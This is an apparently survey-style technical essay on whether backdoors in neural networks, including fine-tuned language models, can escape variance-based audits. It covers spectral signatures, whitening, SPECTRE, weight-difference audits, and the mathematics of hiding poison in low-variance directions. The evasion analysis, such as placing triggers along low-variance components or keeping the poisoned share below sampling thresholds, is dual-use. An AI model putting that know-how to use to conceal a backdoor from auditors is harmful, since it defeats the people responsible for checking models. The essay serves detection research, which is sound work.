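# Can hidden changes to an AI model escape audits that look for unusual variance?

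## What a variance-based audit measures

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*, such as a rare phrase or a small mark on an image. On other inputs the network behaves as its users expect. One family of methods for finding backdoors and other hidden changes to a model uses statistics of variance. A researcher collects numbers from inside the network, finds the directions in which they vary most, and checks whether any examples or directions stand out. These methods have caught many backdoors, but it is an open question whether somebody could escape them by placing a change in directions where the numbers hardly vary.

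The question arises because few people train the models they use. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a public platform for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models there in 2025 and noted that users increasingly publish fine-tuned versions, which they have trained further on their own examples. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the platform, which found five malicious models. In the main campaign, the attacker put malware at the end of the model file and later altered the template that wraps each prompt. A file scanner can find such changes, but a backdoor in the model's weights contains no foreign code for it to detect, because the altered weights are numbers like the rest.

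Ordinary testing does not help much either. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, planted a backdoor in an image classifier with as few as 250 poisoned training images, 5% of the examples for one label. The classifier was as accurate as a clean one, at 92–93%, yet it put close to 90% of the images with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a language model that learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city, but to agree with the user when the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the same question. Nobody would type that phrase by chance, and a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) allows far too many phrases to try. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, define a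 backdoor attack as one in which the trigger works and performance on clean inputs stays about the same.

### Modifier, remover and auditor

The *modifier* makes the hidden change. The *remover* tries to undo it, usually by further training. The *auditor* tries to find out whether anyone made a change, and where.

Any of these roles can be played with good or bad intentions. In most work on backdoors, the modifier is an attacker and the remover is a defender, while in work on unlearning the reverse is true. In *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), the modifier is a developer who deletes dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it, and the remover is an attacker who fine-tunes the model to bring the knowledge back. *RepSelect* confines the deletion to low-variance directions because fine-tuning mostly acts on other directions. A malicious modifier might want the same durability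 for a backdoor, as well as concealment.

Auditors seem to face much the same problem with backdoored models as with models whose developers made them unlearn a topic. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applied a single detection method to both.

### A long thin cloud

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of *weights*, does some further arithmetic, and passes the result on. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The vector that a layer computes for a given input is its *activation*, which changes from input to input.

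Suppose an auditor runs $n$ inputs through the model and records the activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ at one layer, with mean $\mu$. Their *covariance* is the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\mu)(a_i-\mu)^\top,$$

and the variance of the activations along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the *principal components*, a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its own direction. In practice people often get them from a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of terms $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, ordered by the size of the *singular values* $\sigma_i$. If the rows of the matrix are the activations minus their mean, then the $v_i$ are the principal components and the variances are $\sigma_i^2/n$. But the decomposition works on any matrix, including ones that do not describe a cloud of data.

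In a two-dimensional example, the activations form a long thin cloud with a standard deviation of 10 along its long axis and 1 along its short axis. One point in twenty belongs to a poisoned group, which has the same shape as the rest but sits 6 units away along the short axis. On a plot, the group would be visible as a second, fainter streak beside the main one. But it raises the variance along the short axis only from 1 to $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 6^2 \approx 2.7$, while the variance along the long axis is still 100. The top principal component therefore still points along the long axis, and an auditor who scores each point by its position on that axis gets the same distribution of scores for both groups. The poisoned group would have to be about 46 units away before the variance along the short axis exceeded the variance along the long one.

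An auditor who knows the shape of the clean cloud can divide each axis by its clean standard deviation. This is called *whitening*, and it gives the clean points a variance of 1 in every direction. The poisoned group is still 6 units out, and the top principal component now points towards it. If the modifier had instead moved the group 6 units along the long axis, it would be less than one standard deviation from the centre, and whitening would not have revealed it. A low-variance direction therefore hides a change well from an auditor who checks only the top component, but poorly from one who knows how clean data vary.

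The *low-variance subspace* consists of the directions that remain after removing the top principal components. Researchers choose how many components count as "top". Tran and colleagues use one, while Sondej and colleagues damp the top 512 by default, so the hundredth component would be low-variance by the first standard but not the second.

### Variance of what?

The literature measures the variance of several different things, and a claim that some change is "low-variance" means little until one knows which.

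Tran and colleagues take every training image with a given label and compute the covariance of the activations at a late layer. In one experiment, planes carrying the trigger and the label "bird" shifted the mean activation for that label by only 6.2, against a mean vector of length 79, but raised the top singular value of the covariance from 1,194 to 1,613. Triggered cars labelled as cats raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. In the picture above, these groups sat far enough out to stretch the whole cloud. Tran and colleagues named the resulting trace a *spectral signature*.

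They also tried the calculation on the raw pixels, but it failed. Some of their triggers were a single pixel, which is tiny compared with the differences between photographs. Their explanation is that the trigger predicts the label so well that training makes the network amplify it, so the poisoned images stand out a few layers later.

Training does not necessarily amplify every feature a model uses, though. A feature can fully control part of the model's behaviour and still contribute little variance, which is a problem for auditors. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned two yes-or-no classifications of the same inputs, one simple and one highly nonlinear. It generalised perfectly on both, but at the layer just before the output the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the nonlinear one about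 5%. The top principal components sorted the inputs by the simple feature alone. This happened without any attempt to hide the nonlinear feature, partly because the network learns the simple feature earlier and partly because there are several inequivalent ways to compute a nonlinear feature, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. The network was a toy trained on artificial data, but the paper reports similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

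Training gradients are another object again. A gradient specifies how to change the weights so as to change the model's error. For a single layer, the update that comes out of a training text is

$$\Delta W = \sum_t g_t \otimes a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the activation entering the layer at token $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient at the layer's output, and $\otimes$ is the outer product. A direction is large in this matrix if inputs often activate it, if the error depends on it strongly, or both. When Sondej and colleagues write of low-variance directions they mean directions in this matrix, computed on texts that contain the knowledge to be deleted. They found a 65% overlap between the top 50 directions of the gradient and the top 50 principal components of the activations on those texts. That makes the one a fair stand-in for the other, but hardly the same thing. An auditor who measures activations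 on everyday text is looking at a different cloud from theirs.

Audits of weight matrices don't require any inputs. For fine-tuned models, auditors usually study the *weight difference*, the modified model's weights minus the original model's. Its singular values measure how strongly fine-tuning changed the layer's response to each input direction, regardless of how often real inputs point in that direction. Some detectors also use the spread of the individual entries, such as whether a few are far larger than the rest.

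A rare trigger can be very hard to detect in a model's activations even when it shows clearly in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan show this with a published chat model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They collected activations for 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones, then added harmful prompts with the trigger. With 313 triggered prompts, the first two principal components separated them from the rest. With only 10, they did not, because such a small group adds little variance unless it lies very far from the rest. A direction taken from the weight difference at the fourth layer separated the triggered prompts cleanly. That direction ranked twelfth by singular value, so an auditor who checked only the first few would have missed it.

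A backdoor can also escape a comparison of weights but be detectable in the activations. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared weights, activations and output probabilities on the same backdoored models, and were able to build backdoors of this kind.

### What the auditor holds

Which of these quantities an auditor can measure depends on what the auditor has been able to get hold of. The possibilities, roughly from most to least generous, are these:

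- All of the training data, poisoned examples included. The auditor can compute an activation for every training example and search for an odd group. Tran and colleagues assume this, because their user trains the model personally on data from an untrusted source. People who download a finished model seldom have the data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, give this as the reason why the programme concentrated on finished models.
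- Some clean data, but no poisoned examples. This is the assumption in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026). Clean data are enough to estimate the shape of the clean cloud, which is what whitening needs. They contain no point from the displaced group, so their own covariance cannot reveal it.
- The original model. Subtraction then gives the weight difference, and the auditor can also run both models on the same text and compare. Khilar adds a handful of innocent fine-tunes of the same original, for a reason that recalls the long thin cloud. When he ranked all tokens by how strongly the weight difference acts on them, the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. Fine-tunes of one model tend to amplify the same directions, and the auditor has to know those directions to discount them.
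- Only the suspect's weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, work with LoRA adapters, small files that store a fine-tune separately from the model it modifies. An adapter is already a weight difference, so there is nothing to subtract. Their detector did need 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per model family to learn from, which is a good deal more than the suspect's weights. With a complete model and no original, the outlook is worse: when Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the raw weights instead of the difference, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.
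- Nothing but the ability to send prompts and read replies. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) treats this as the realistic position of someone who downloads a model. Such an auditor cannot compute any of the internal variances described above.

These assumptions are easy to overlook when comparing results. A 100% detection rate for an auditor with labelled examples of poisoned adapters does not guarantee the same rate for an auditor who has only one downloaded adapter and does not know where it came from.

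### Detecting, locating and removing

*Detecting* a change means establishing that it exists. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues does only this, labeling each adapter benign or poisoned. Every fine-tune alters the weights, so a difference from the original proves only that somebody fine-tuned the model. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts with the trigger included but with normal answers. Two of their results looked like detections until the controls produced the same signal.

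*Locating* a change can mean finding the poisoned training examples, the layers and directions involved, or the trigger itself. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, Khilar's method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. Resetting every scanned weight to its original value still left the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, at 0.97, so those weights held a correlate of the trigger but not the mechanism behind it.

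*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models that switch from English to French or German at a trigger. Some activation features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it.

*Removing* a change means ending its effect without damaging the rest of the model. This can be simple if the auditor has the training data. Tran and colleagues, for example, delete the suspicious examples and retrain from scratch. Removal is much harder with only a finished model, and Reese and colleagues list complete removal as an unsolved problem because some of the backdoor may survive the repair. But removing a change does not always require locating it. In experiments by Sondej and colleagues, the attacker fine-tunes on text about the deleted subject without knowing which directions the developer edited.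 If that attack fails, the edit is durable, but the failure does not show whether an auditor with the original model could find it.

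## Theory: when a change shows up in the covariance

An auditor who has the training data can use the top principal component of the activations to find a group of poisoned examples, if that component points towards the group. Whether it does depends on the group's size, its distance from the clean examples, and how much the clean examples vary in other directions.

### The spectral signature algorithm

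Besides the training data, the algorithm of Tran and colleagues needs an upper bound on how many examples somebody has poisoned. It goes like this:

1. Train the network on all the data, poison included.
2. Pick a late layer. For one label at a time, record the activation $a_i$ of every training example with that label, and subtract the mean $\mu$.
3. Stack the centred activations as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$, which is the top principal component.
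4. Give each example the outlier score $\tau_i = ((a_i-\mu)\cdot v)^2$.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the upper bound.
6. Retrain from a fresh random initialisation on what remains.

The score is squared because a poisoned group may lie at either end of the component. The user does not know which label the attacker targeted, so steps 2 to 5 run for every label, and clean labels lose examples too. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. With an upper bound of 250, the method deletes 375 of those images per label.

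Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler scores, the length of the activation vector and its projection onto a random direction. With 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the two groups overlapped heavily on both. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular gap between two groups, so projecting onto it captures very little of the gap. The top principal component does better because a large enough gap adds enough variance along its own direction to shift the component towards that direction.

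### How large a gap is large enough

Let $D$ be the distribution of clean activations for one label and $W$ that of the poisoned ones. The auditor sees the mixture $F = (1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon W$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $v$ is the top eigenvector of the mixture's covariance. Tran and colleagues call $D$ and $W$ *$\varepsilon$-spectrally separable* if some threshold $t > 0$ satisfies

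$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[|\langle X-\mu_F, v\rangle| > t\big] < \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_{X\sim W}\big[|\langle X-\mu_F, v\rangle| < t\big] < \varepsilon .$$

This means that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples score above the threshold $t$, and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones score below it. Because clean examples are far more numerous, an auditor who deletes everything above $t$ could still lose nearly as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

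Their main lemma gives a condition for separability. Suppose neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and $\varepsilon < 1/2$. Then the groups are $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof starts from an identity for the covariance of a mixture. With $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$,

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

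The first two terms are the spread within the groups, and the third is the extra variance that comes from the gap between them. The variance along $v$ is the largest there is, so it is at least as large as the variance along $\Delta$, which is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. But the spread within the groups contributes at most $\sigma^2$ to the variance along $v$. Putting the two together,

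$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2 \le \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 .$$

If $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, this implies $\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 4\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. (The paper states the weaker bound $2\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, but its argument gives $4\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, which is required for the next step.) The two means are therefore at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along $v$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from its own mean, so a cut halfway between the means misclassifies at most about $\varepsilon$ of each group. The definition measures distance from the mean of the mixture rather than from the clean mean, which requires slightly more separation when $\varepsilon$ is large. Tran and colleagues did not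 try to find the best constants.

The paper also proves a version for finite data, which replaces the 6 with a 10. This version requires $n$ on the order of $d\log n/\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions.

The condition is sufficient but often much stronger than necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution and real activations are rarely that bad. For two round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and a poisoned share of 5%, the lemma requires a gap of about 11. But a gap of 5 already raises the variance in its own direction from 1 to about 2.2, which makes that direction the top component, and a threshold of 2.5 then misplaces under 2% of either group. An attacker who keeps the gap below the lemma's bound therefore can't be sure of escaping, and a separate calculation is needed to show when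 the audit fails.

### The blind spot

Suppose the poisoned group has the same covariance $\Sigma$ as the clean examples but sits a distance $\delta$ away along a unit vector $u$. Suppose also that $u$ is a principal component of the clean data, with variance $\lambda$. The identity above becomes

$$\Sigma_F = \Sigma + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2\, uu^\top .$$

The added term acts on $u$ alone. Every principal component of the clean data is still a principal component of the mixture, and the only variance to change is the one along $u$, which rises to

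$$\lambda + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2 .$$

If the largest clean variance $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeds this value, the mixture's top component is unchanged and exactly perpendicular to the gap.

For example, let the clean variance along $u$ be $\lambda = 0.25$, the shift $\delta = 3$, the poisoned share $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and the largest clean variance 4. The clean standard deviation along $u$ is 0.5, so the two groups lie six standard deviations apart. But the poison adds only $0.03 \times 0.97 \times 9 \approx 0.26$ to the variance along $u$, for a total of about 0.51. The top component, with a variance of 4, is in a different direction. Deleting the top 4.5% of scores therefore removes about 4.5% of the poison, about as much as deleting examples at random would.

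The modifier has a lot of room here. The top component turns towards the poisoned group only once

$$\delta^2 > \frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which in the example means a shift of more than 11.3 units, or nearly 23 standard deviations along $u$. The limit grows as the poisoned share shrinks: with a quarter of the poison, the group can sit about twice as far out.

The same arithmetic explains why the audit did work on the triggered planes that Tran and colleagues labelled as birds. With 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, the reported shift of 6.2 in the overall mean implies that the two groups' means were about 68 apart. If the published singular values are those of the centred activation matrix, the reading that makes the figures consistent, the largest clean variance was about 285. The lemma would then require a gap of at least 137, twice the actual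 one. But the gap added about 384 to the variance in its own direction, more than the largest clean variance, so the top component turned towards that direction.

When a gap runs diagonally to the principal components, the top component tilts somewhat towards it, making this an intermediate case. The exact blind spot is an idealisation, but it only requires a long, thin cloud with a gap along a short axis.

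### Whitening and its price

Whitening with the clean covariance removes the blind spot. In the example, the shift of 3 becomes $3/0.5 = 6$. The variance along $u$ becomes $1 + 0.03\times0.97\times36 \approx 2.05$, while the variance in every other direction is 1. The top component of the whitened data is therefore $u$, the direction in which the poisoned group is shifted.

The distance that counts is now $r = \|\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\|$, the gap measured in clean standard deviations. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, prove a guarantee in these terms. Their main setting is federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data, but the theorem also covers ordinary training. If both groups are Gaussian, the poisoned one is narrower than the clean one, and

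$$r \ge c\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi},$$

where $\xi$ is the largest variance of the poisoned group after whitening, then filtering cuts the poisoned share from $\varepsilon$ to the order of $\varepsilon^m$. The power $m$ can be any whole number, at the cost of a larger constant $c$. This scales much better than the lemma for unwhitened data. When the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.03%, the gap in the lemma grows tenfold, while $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ grows by about half. Part of the improvement comes from assuming Gaussian data, though, and the theorem needs a great many examples.

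An auditor who has only the contaminated training set does not know the clean covariance, and whitening with the contaminated covariance erases the signal. In the example, the auditor would divide the direction $u$ by its contaminated standard deviation of 0.72 rather than the clean 0.5. The groups would still lie about 4.2 units apart, but the variance would be exactly 1 in every direction, including $u$, so the auditor could not use the covariance to find where to look. Wang and colleagues construct a case that defeats both skipping whitening and whitening with the contaminated covariance. The clean activations vary widely in every direction but one, and the poisoned activations all sit at a single point along that one direction. Without whitening, the top component is nearly perpendicular to the poison, so the poisoned examples score near the centre. The filter then deletes clean examples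 with extreme scores, which raises the poisoned share. With whitening by the contaminated covariance, the top component is no more useful than a random direction.

*Robust estimation* estimates the clean covariance from contaminated data. It limits the influence of any small group of examples, so the contaminated ones don't have to be identified first. For Gaussian data, the method Wang and colleagues use estimates the whitened covariance to within about $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The poisoned group adds about $\varepsilon r^2$ to the whitened variance, so it stands out from the estimation error only if $r^2$ is well above $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is the condition on $r$.

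Ignoring logarithmic factors, the estimator needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples to guarantee this accuracy, and the filtering theorem needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$. A covariance matrix has about $d^2/2$ separate entries to estimate, which helps explain the steep dependence on $d$. At a poisoned share of 3%, the estimator alone would need about 4.6 million examples for $d = 64$ and about 19 billion for $d = 4{,}096$. The filtering theorem would need about 150 million and 620 billion. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training examples per label. These figures omit constants and describe what the proofs require. Robust estimators can work well with far fewer examples, but an auditor who uses them at this scale is relying on experience rather than on the theorem.

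SPECTRE, the detector that Wang and colleagues build on, has a strong record in experiments. It handles the shortage by first projecting the activations onto their top $k$ principal components and discarding the rest. It then estimates the clean covariance robustly, whitens the projected activations, scores the examples and deletes those with the highest scores.

The projection ranks directions by their variance *before* whitening, which brings back a milder form of the blind spot. Suppose the $j$-th largest clean variance is $4/j$. The poisoned direction from the example, with a total variance of 0.51, would rank about eighth, so a detector that keeps 32 components would retain it. Now suppose the modifier instead uses a direction with a clean variance of 0.01 and a shift of 0.6. The groups are still six standard deviations apart, and perfect whitening would reveal them just as clearly.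 But the total variance is only about 0.02, which ranks around 195th, so the detector discards the direction before whitening begins. Wang and colleagues, who set $k$ to 32 in their experiments, say the projection saves computation and is less critical to the filter than whitening. That seems right for poison that leaves at least a moderate trace in the raw variance, but when the shift is in a very low-variance direction, the projection determines whether the detector can find it.

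### How many examples the auditor needs

Keeping every direction also adds sampling error, even if the auditor knows the clean covariance exactly. The covariance of a finite sample differs from the true one, and the errors add up when there are many directions. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances along the principal components of $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions range from about $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, so the largest is well above 1 purely by chance.

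Now let a poisoned group add a variance $\theta$ in one direction, so that the true variance there is $1+\theta$. Whether this shows in the sample depends on a threshold named after the mathematicians Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. If $\theta$ is below $\sqrt{d/n}$, the largest sample variance is about what it would be without any poison, and the top component is almost perpendicular to the poisoned direction. If $\theta$ is above $\sqrt{d/n}$, the largest sample variance rises to about

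$$(1+\theta)\left(1+\frac{d/n}{\theta}\right),$$

which lies beyond the range that chance produces. The top component then makes an angle $\phi$ with the poisoned direction, where

$$\cos^2\phi \approx \frac{1-(d/n)/\theta^2}{1+(d/n)/\theta}.$$

These are limits for large $n$ and $d$ with a fixed ratio, but they are good approximations at the sizes that matter here. In the running example $\theta \approx 1.05$. With $n = 5{,}000$, about the size of one CIFAR-10 label, the results are as follows:

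| | $d = 64$ | $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the added variance | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Largest sample variance without poison | 1.24 | 3.63 |
| Largest sample variance with poison | 2.07 | 3.65 |
| Cosine between top component and poisoned direction | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Poisoned examples needed to reach the threshold | about 16 | about 130 |

With 64 dimensions, the audit works easily. There are 150 poisoned examples, nearly ten times as many as the threshold requires, and the top component points almost exactly in the poisoned direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the added variance is barely above the threshold. The largest sample variance is 3.65 instead of 3.63, a difference not much bigger than the random variation between samples. The top component is about 68 degrees from the poisoned direction, so on a new batch of inputs the groups would be 2.3 standard deviations apart along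 the top component instead of 6. If the modifier halved the number of poisoned examples to 75, the top component would contain almost no information about the poisoned direction, and the auditor would need to know something else about that direction, for example that it is sparse.

This analysis assumes that the auditor knows the clean covariance. An estimate from 5,000 clean examples would have the same noise. In 4,096 dimensions, the smallest variance in such an estimate is about 0.009 when the true variance is 1. Whitening with this estimate would inflate the variance in that direction more than a hundredfold, making ordinary clean inputs look like extreme outliers.

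So the auditor faces a tradeoff in choosing how many components to keep. Cutting 4,096 dimensions to 64 lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.11 if the poisoned direction is among those kept, but no number of examples will help if it is discarded. More data eases the tradeoff by letting the auditor keep more directions, but when the size of the training set is fixed, the modifier may be able to hide the change in the directions the auditor has to discard.

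### The directions that make the strongest triggers

The calculations so far took the poisoned direction as given. But a modifier who cares only about whether the backdoor works has reason to prefer low-variance directions.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a model with two classes of data. The classes are Gaussian with opposite means and the same covariance $C$, and the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples. An attacker takes some examples from one class, adds a trigger to each and changes the label to the other class. The trigger is a unit vector $v$ times a strength $s$. The victim then trains a linear classifier, such as a logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. At test time the attacker uses a trigger of fixed strength, for example because they can put only a small sticker on a road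 sign.

The central quantity is how strongly the trained weights respond to the trigger direction. For a classifier trained with squared error, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, this response is approximately

$$h(s) = \frac{A\,g\,s}{B+K\,g\,s^2}, \qquad g = v^\top(\rho I+\tau C)^{-1}v .$$

Here $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty, and $A$, $B$, $K$ and $\tau$ are positive numbers that do not depend on the trigger direction. The direction matters only through $g$, and the response increases with $g$ at any fixed strength. Along a principal component with variance $\lambda$, $g$ equals $1/(\rho+\tau\lambda)$, so it is greatest along the component with the smallest variance. Flynn and colleagues conclude that this component, the minimum eigenvector of the covariance, is the most damaging trigger direction.

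Intuitively, when a classifier relies on a direction in which ordinary inputs vary a lot, that variation adds noise to its output. A direction in which ordinary inputs hardly vary adds little noise, so clean examples do little to stop the classifier from responding to a trigger there. A trigger of a given length is also many standard deviations long in such a direction.

The experiments testing the theory used two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles, with about 9,600 training images of 3,072 pixel values each, 5% of them poisoned. For logistic regression, results on the real photographs closely matched both the theory and results on artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance. Another experiment used ResNet-18, a much deeper image classifier that the theory does not cover, with triggers along 20 principal components spanning the full range of variances. Over 25 runs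 per component, the backdoor worked best along the low-variance components. The proof about the minimum eigenvector holds only for squared error, so for logistic regression and deep networks the evidence is numerical.

$h(s)$ also has a peak. The response grows with $s$ when the training trigger is weak, but shrinks roughly as $1/s$ when it is strong, because a classifier can fit a very strong trigger with a very small weight in its direction. When the attacker later presents the weaker test trigger, that small weight is not enough to change the label. Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak also exists for logistic regression, and they observed one in ResNet-18. Accuracy on clean images also rose with the strength of the training trigger. A weakly triggered airplane labelled "automobile" is mostly a mislabelled airplane, and it distorts what the classifier learns about airplanes, whereas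 a strong trigger accounts for the wrong label by itself. A stronger training trigger can thus help the defender by both weakening the attack and improving clean accuracy. It may also help an auditor, since the variance that a shift adds grows with the square of its length.

An earlier proof also favours low-variance directions, but seems to differ on how strong the trigger should be. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) call an attack successful if the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs is of the same order as a clean model's error on clean inputs. For Gaussian classes with a common covariance, they show that the best trigger of a given length lies along the eigenvector with the smallest variance, and that its squared length must grow at least as fast as $\ln n$. If the clean data do not vary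 in some direction, a trigger of any length along it succeeds. In their model a longer trigger is always better. The difference arises because they use the same trigger in training and at test time, so the attacker never has to use a weaker one.

Their experiments provide weaker evidence about direction than their proofs do. In a two-dimensional simulation, the backdoor worked best when the trigger pointed along the low-variance axis, but that axis was also perpendicular to the line between the two classes, so either fact could explain the result. They also compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the three more elaborate ones changed low-variance dimensions the most. But they measured each change in standard deviations, which by itself makes changes in low-variance dimensions look large.

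If the trigger shifts the measured quantity directly, a modifier faces a trade-off between making the backdoor work well and hiding it from a whitened audit. A shift of 3 along the direction with variance 0.25 is six standard deviations, so the trigger is strong, and whitening exposes it even though the top raw component misses it. Along the direction with variance 4, the same shift is only 1.5 standard deviations. After whitening, it adds less than 0.07 to the variance, which is below the threshold of 0.11 even with 64 dimensions and 5,000 examples. The top raw component now points towards the poisoned group, but the groups overlap so much that the algorithm of Tran and colleagues would delete only about a quarter of the poisoned examples. However, the classifier also has more trouble telling this trigger apart from ordinary variation.

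The implications for audits of deep networks are less clear. Flynn and colleagues measured how often the backdoor worked, not how easily an auditor could find it, and they used the covariance of the pixels. Auditors usually work with activations, and training can make the covariance of those very different from that of the pixels. Tran and colleagues, for example, could detect single-pixel triggers in late layers but not in the raw images. A modifier who picks a low-variance direction in the inputs therefore may not get a low-variance direction in the activations.

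## Experiments: detectors on poisoned training data

The theory does not determine whether poison in a real network ends up in the top component of the activations, a lower one, or one that the auditor discards. Researchers have studied this mostly with small image classifiers, and the best-known results date from 2018 to 2022. These experiments mostly tested detectors against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

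### The top component on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues ran their algorithm on CIFAR-10 with eight pairs of labels, such as airplanes labelled as birds. For each pair they chose a random trigger (a single pixel, an X or an L, in some colour and position) and added 250 or 500 mislabelled images that carried it. They used activations from a layer near the output because the method removed the most poison there on average. An auditor could not have known which layer worked best, but Tran and colleagues report success at many other late layers too.

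Adding the triggered planes labelled as birds gives second and third singular values of 1,207 and 1,130, close to the first and second values for clean birds, 1,194 and 1,116. This supports the earlier calculation that the new top component is due to the poison.

The algorithm removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 runs in the paper's main table. After retraining, the share of triggered images classified as the attacker's target was within one percentage point of the share for a network trained without poisoned images, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%.

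In the worst of these runs, the removal step missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% because 57 images were too few to install the backdoor. This run also had the weakest backdoor before removal, and the run with the next most missed images (24) had the second weakest. Presumably, a network that has only partly learned a trigger doesn't amplify it much, so the poisoned images stand out less.

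Tran and colleagues also tested the method on a class with more varied clean data. They merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", and poisoned it with car images that contained the backdoor trigger. The algorithm removed every poisoned car in all eight runs. The method can therefore tolerate some extra variance in the clean data, but this test doesn't establish how much, because cats and dogs look fairly alike.

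### Looking for clusters

Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced *activation clustering* in 2018. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a version in which the auditor projects the activations for one label onto their top ten principal components, splits them into two clusters with the k-means algorithm, and treats the smaller cluster as poison. This assumes that the poisoned images form a compact minority and that clean images of one label do not. But k-means always returns two clusters, so without a limit on the size of the smaller one (35% of the images by default), the method would flag part of every clean label. It also discards everything outside the top ten components, so it can't detect poison in a low-variance direction.

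SCAn, from 2021, assumes more about the clean data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that SCAn splits each activation into an identity, which all images of a label share, and a variation, such as a person's pose. It uses images of every label to estimate the distribution of variations. For each label, it then tests whether two groups explain the activations better than one, and flags the label if the test statistic exceeds $e^2 \approx 7.39$. A poisoned "bird" label should contain two groups, real birds and triggered planes. Because SCAn measures distances relative to the pooled variation, it gets some of the benefit of whitening and could in principle detect a group that the top component misses.

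### SPECTRE and the lower components

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that a backdoor can be planted with less poison than the plain spectral method needs to detect it. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with images of trucks that had one altered pixel and the label "deer". The plain method removed the backdoor completely when there were 512 or more poisoned images, but it failed with between about 64 and 256, which were still enough to plant a working backdoor. At 125 images, the attack success rate was 62.7% with no defence and 83.4% after the plain method had filtered the data. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of clean images. But the method deletes fewer than 200 of over 5,000 images in this case, so some of the rise may be chance variation between training runs.

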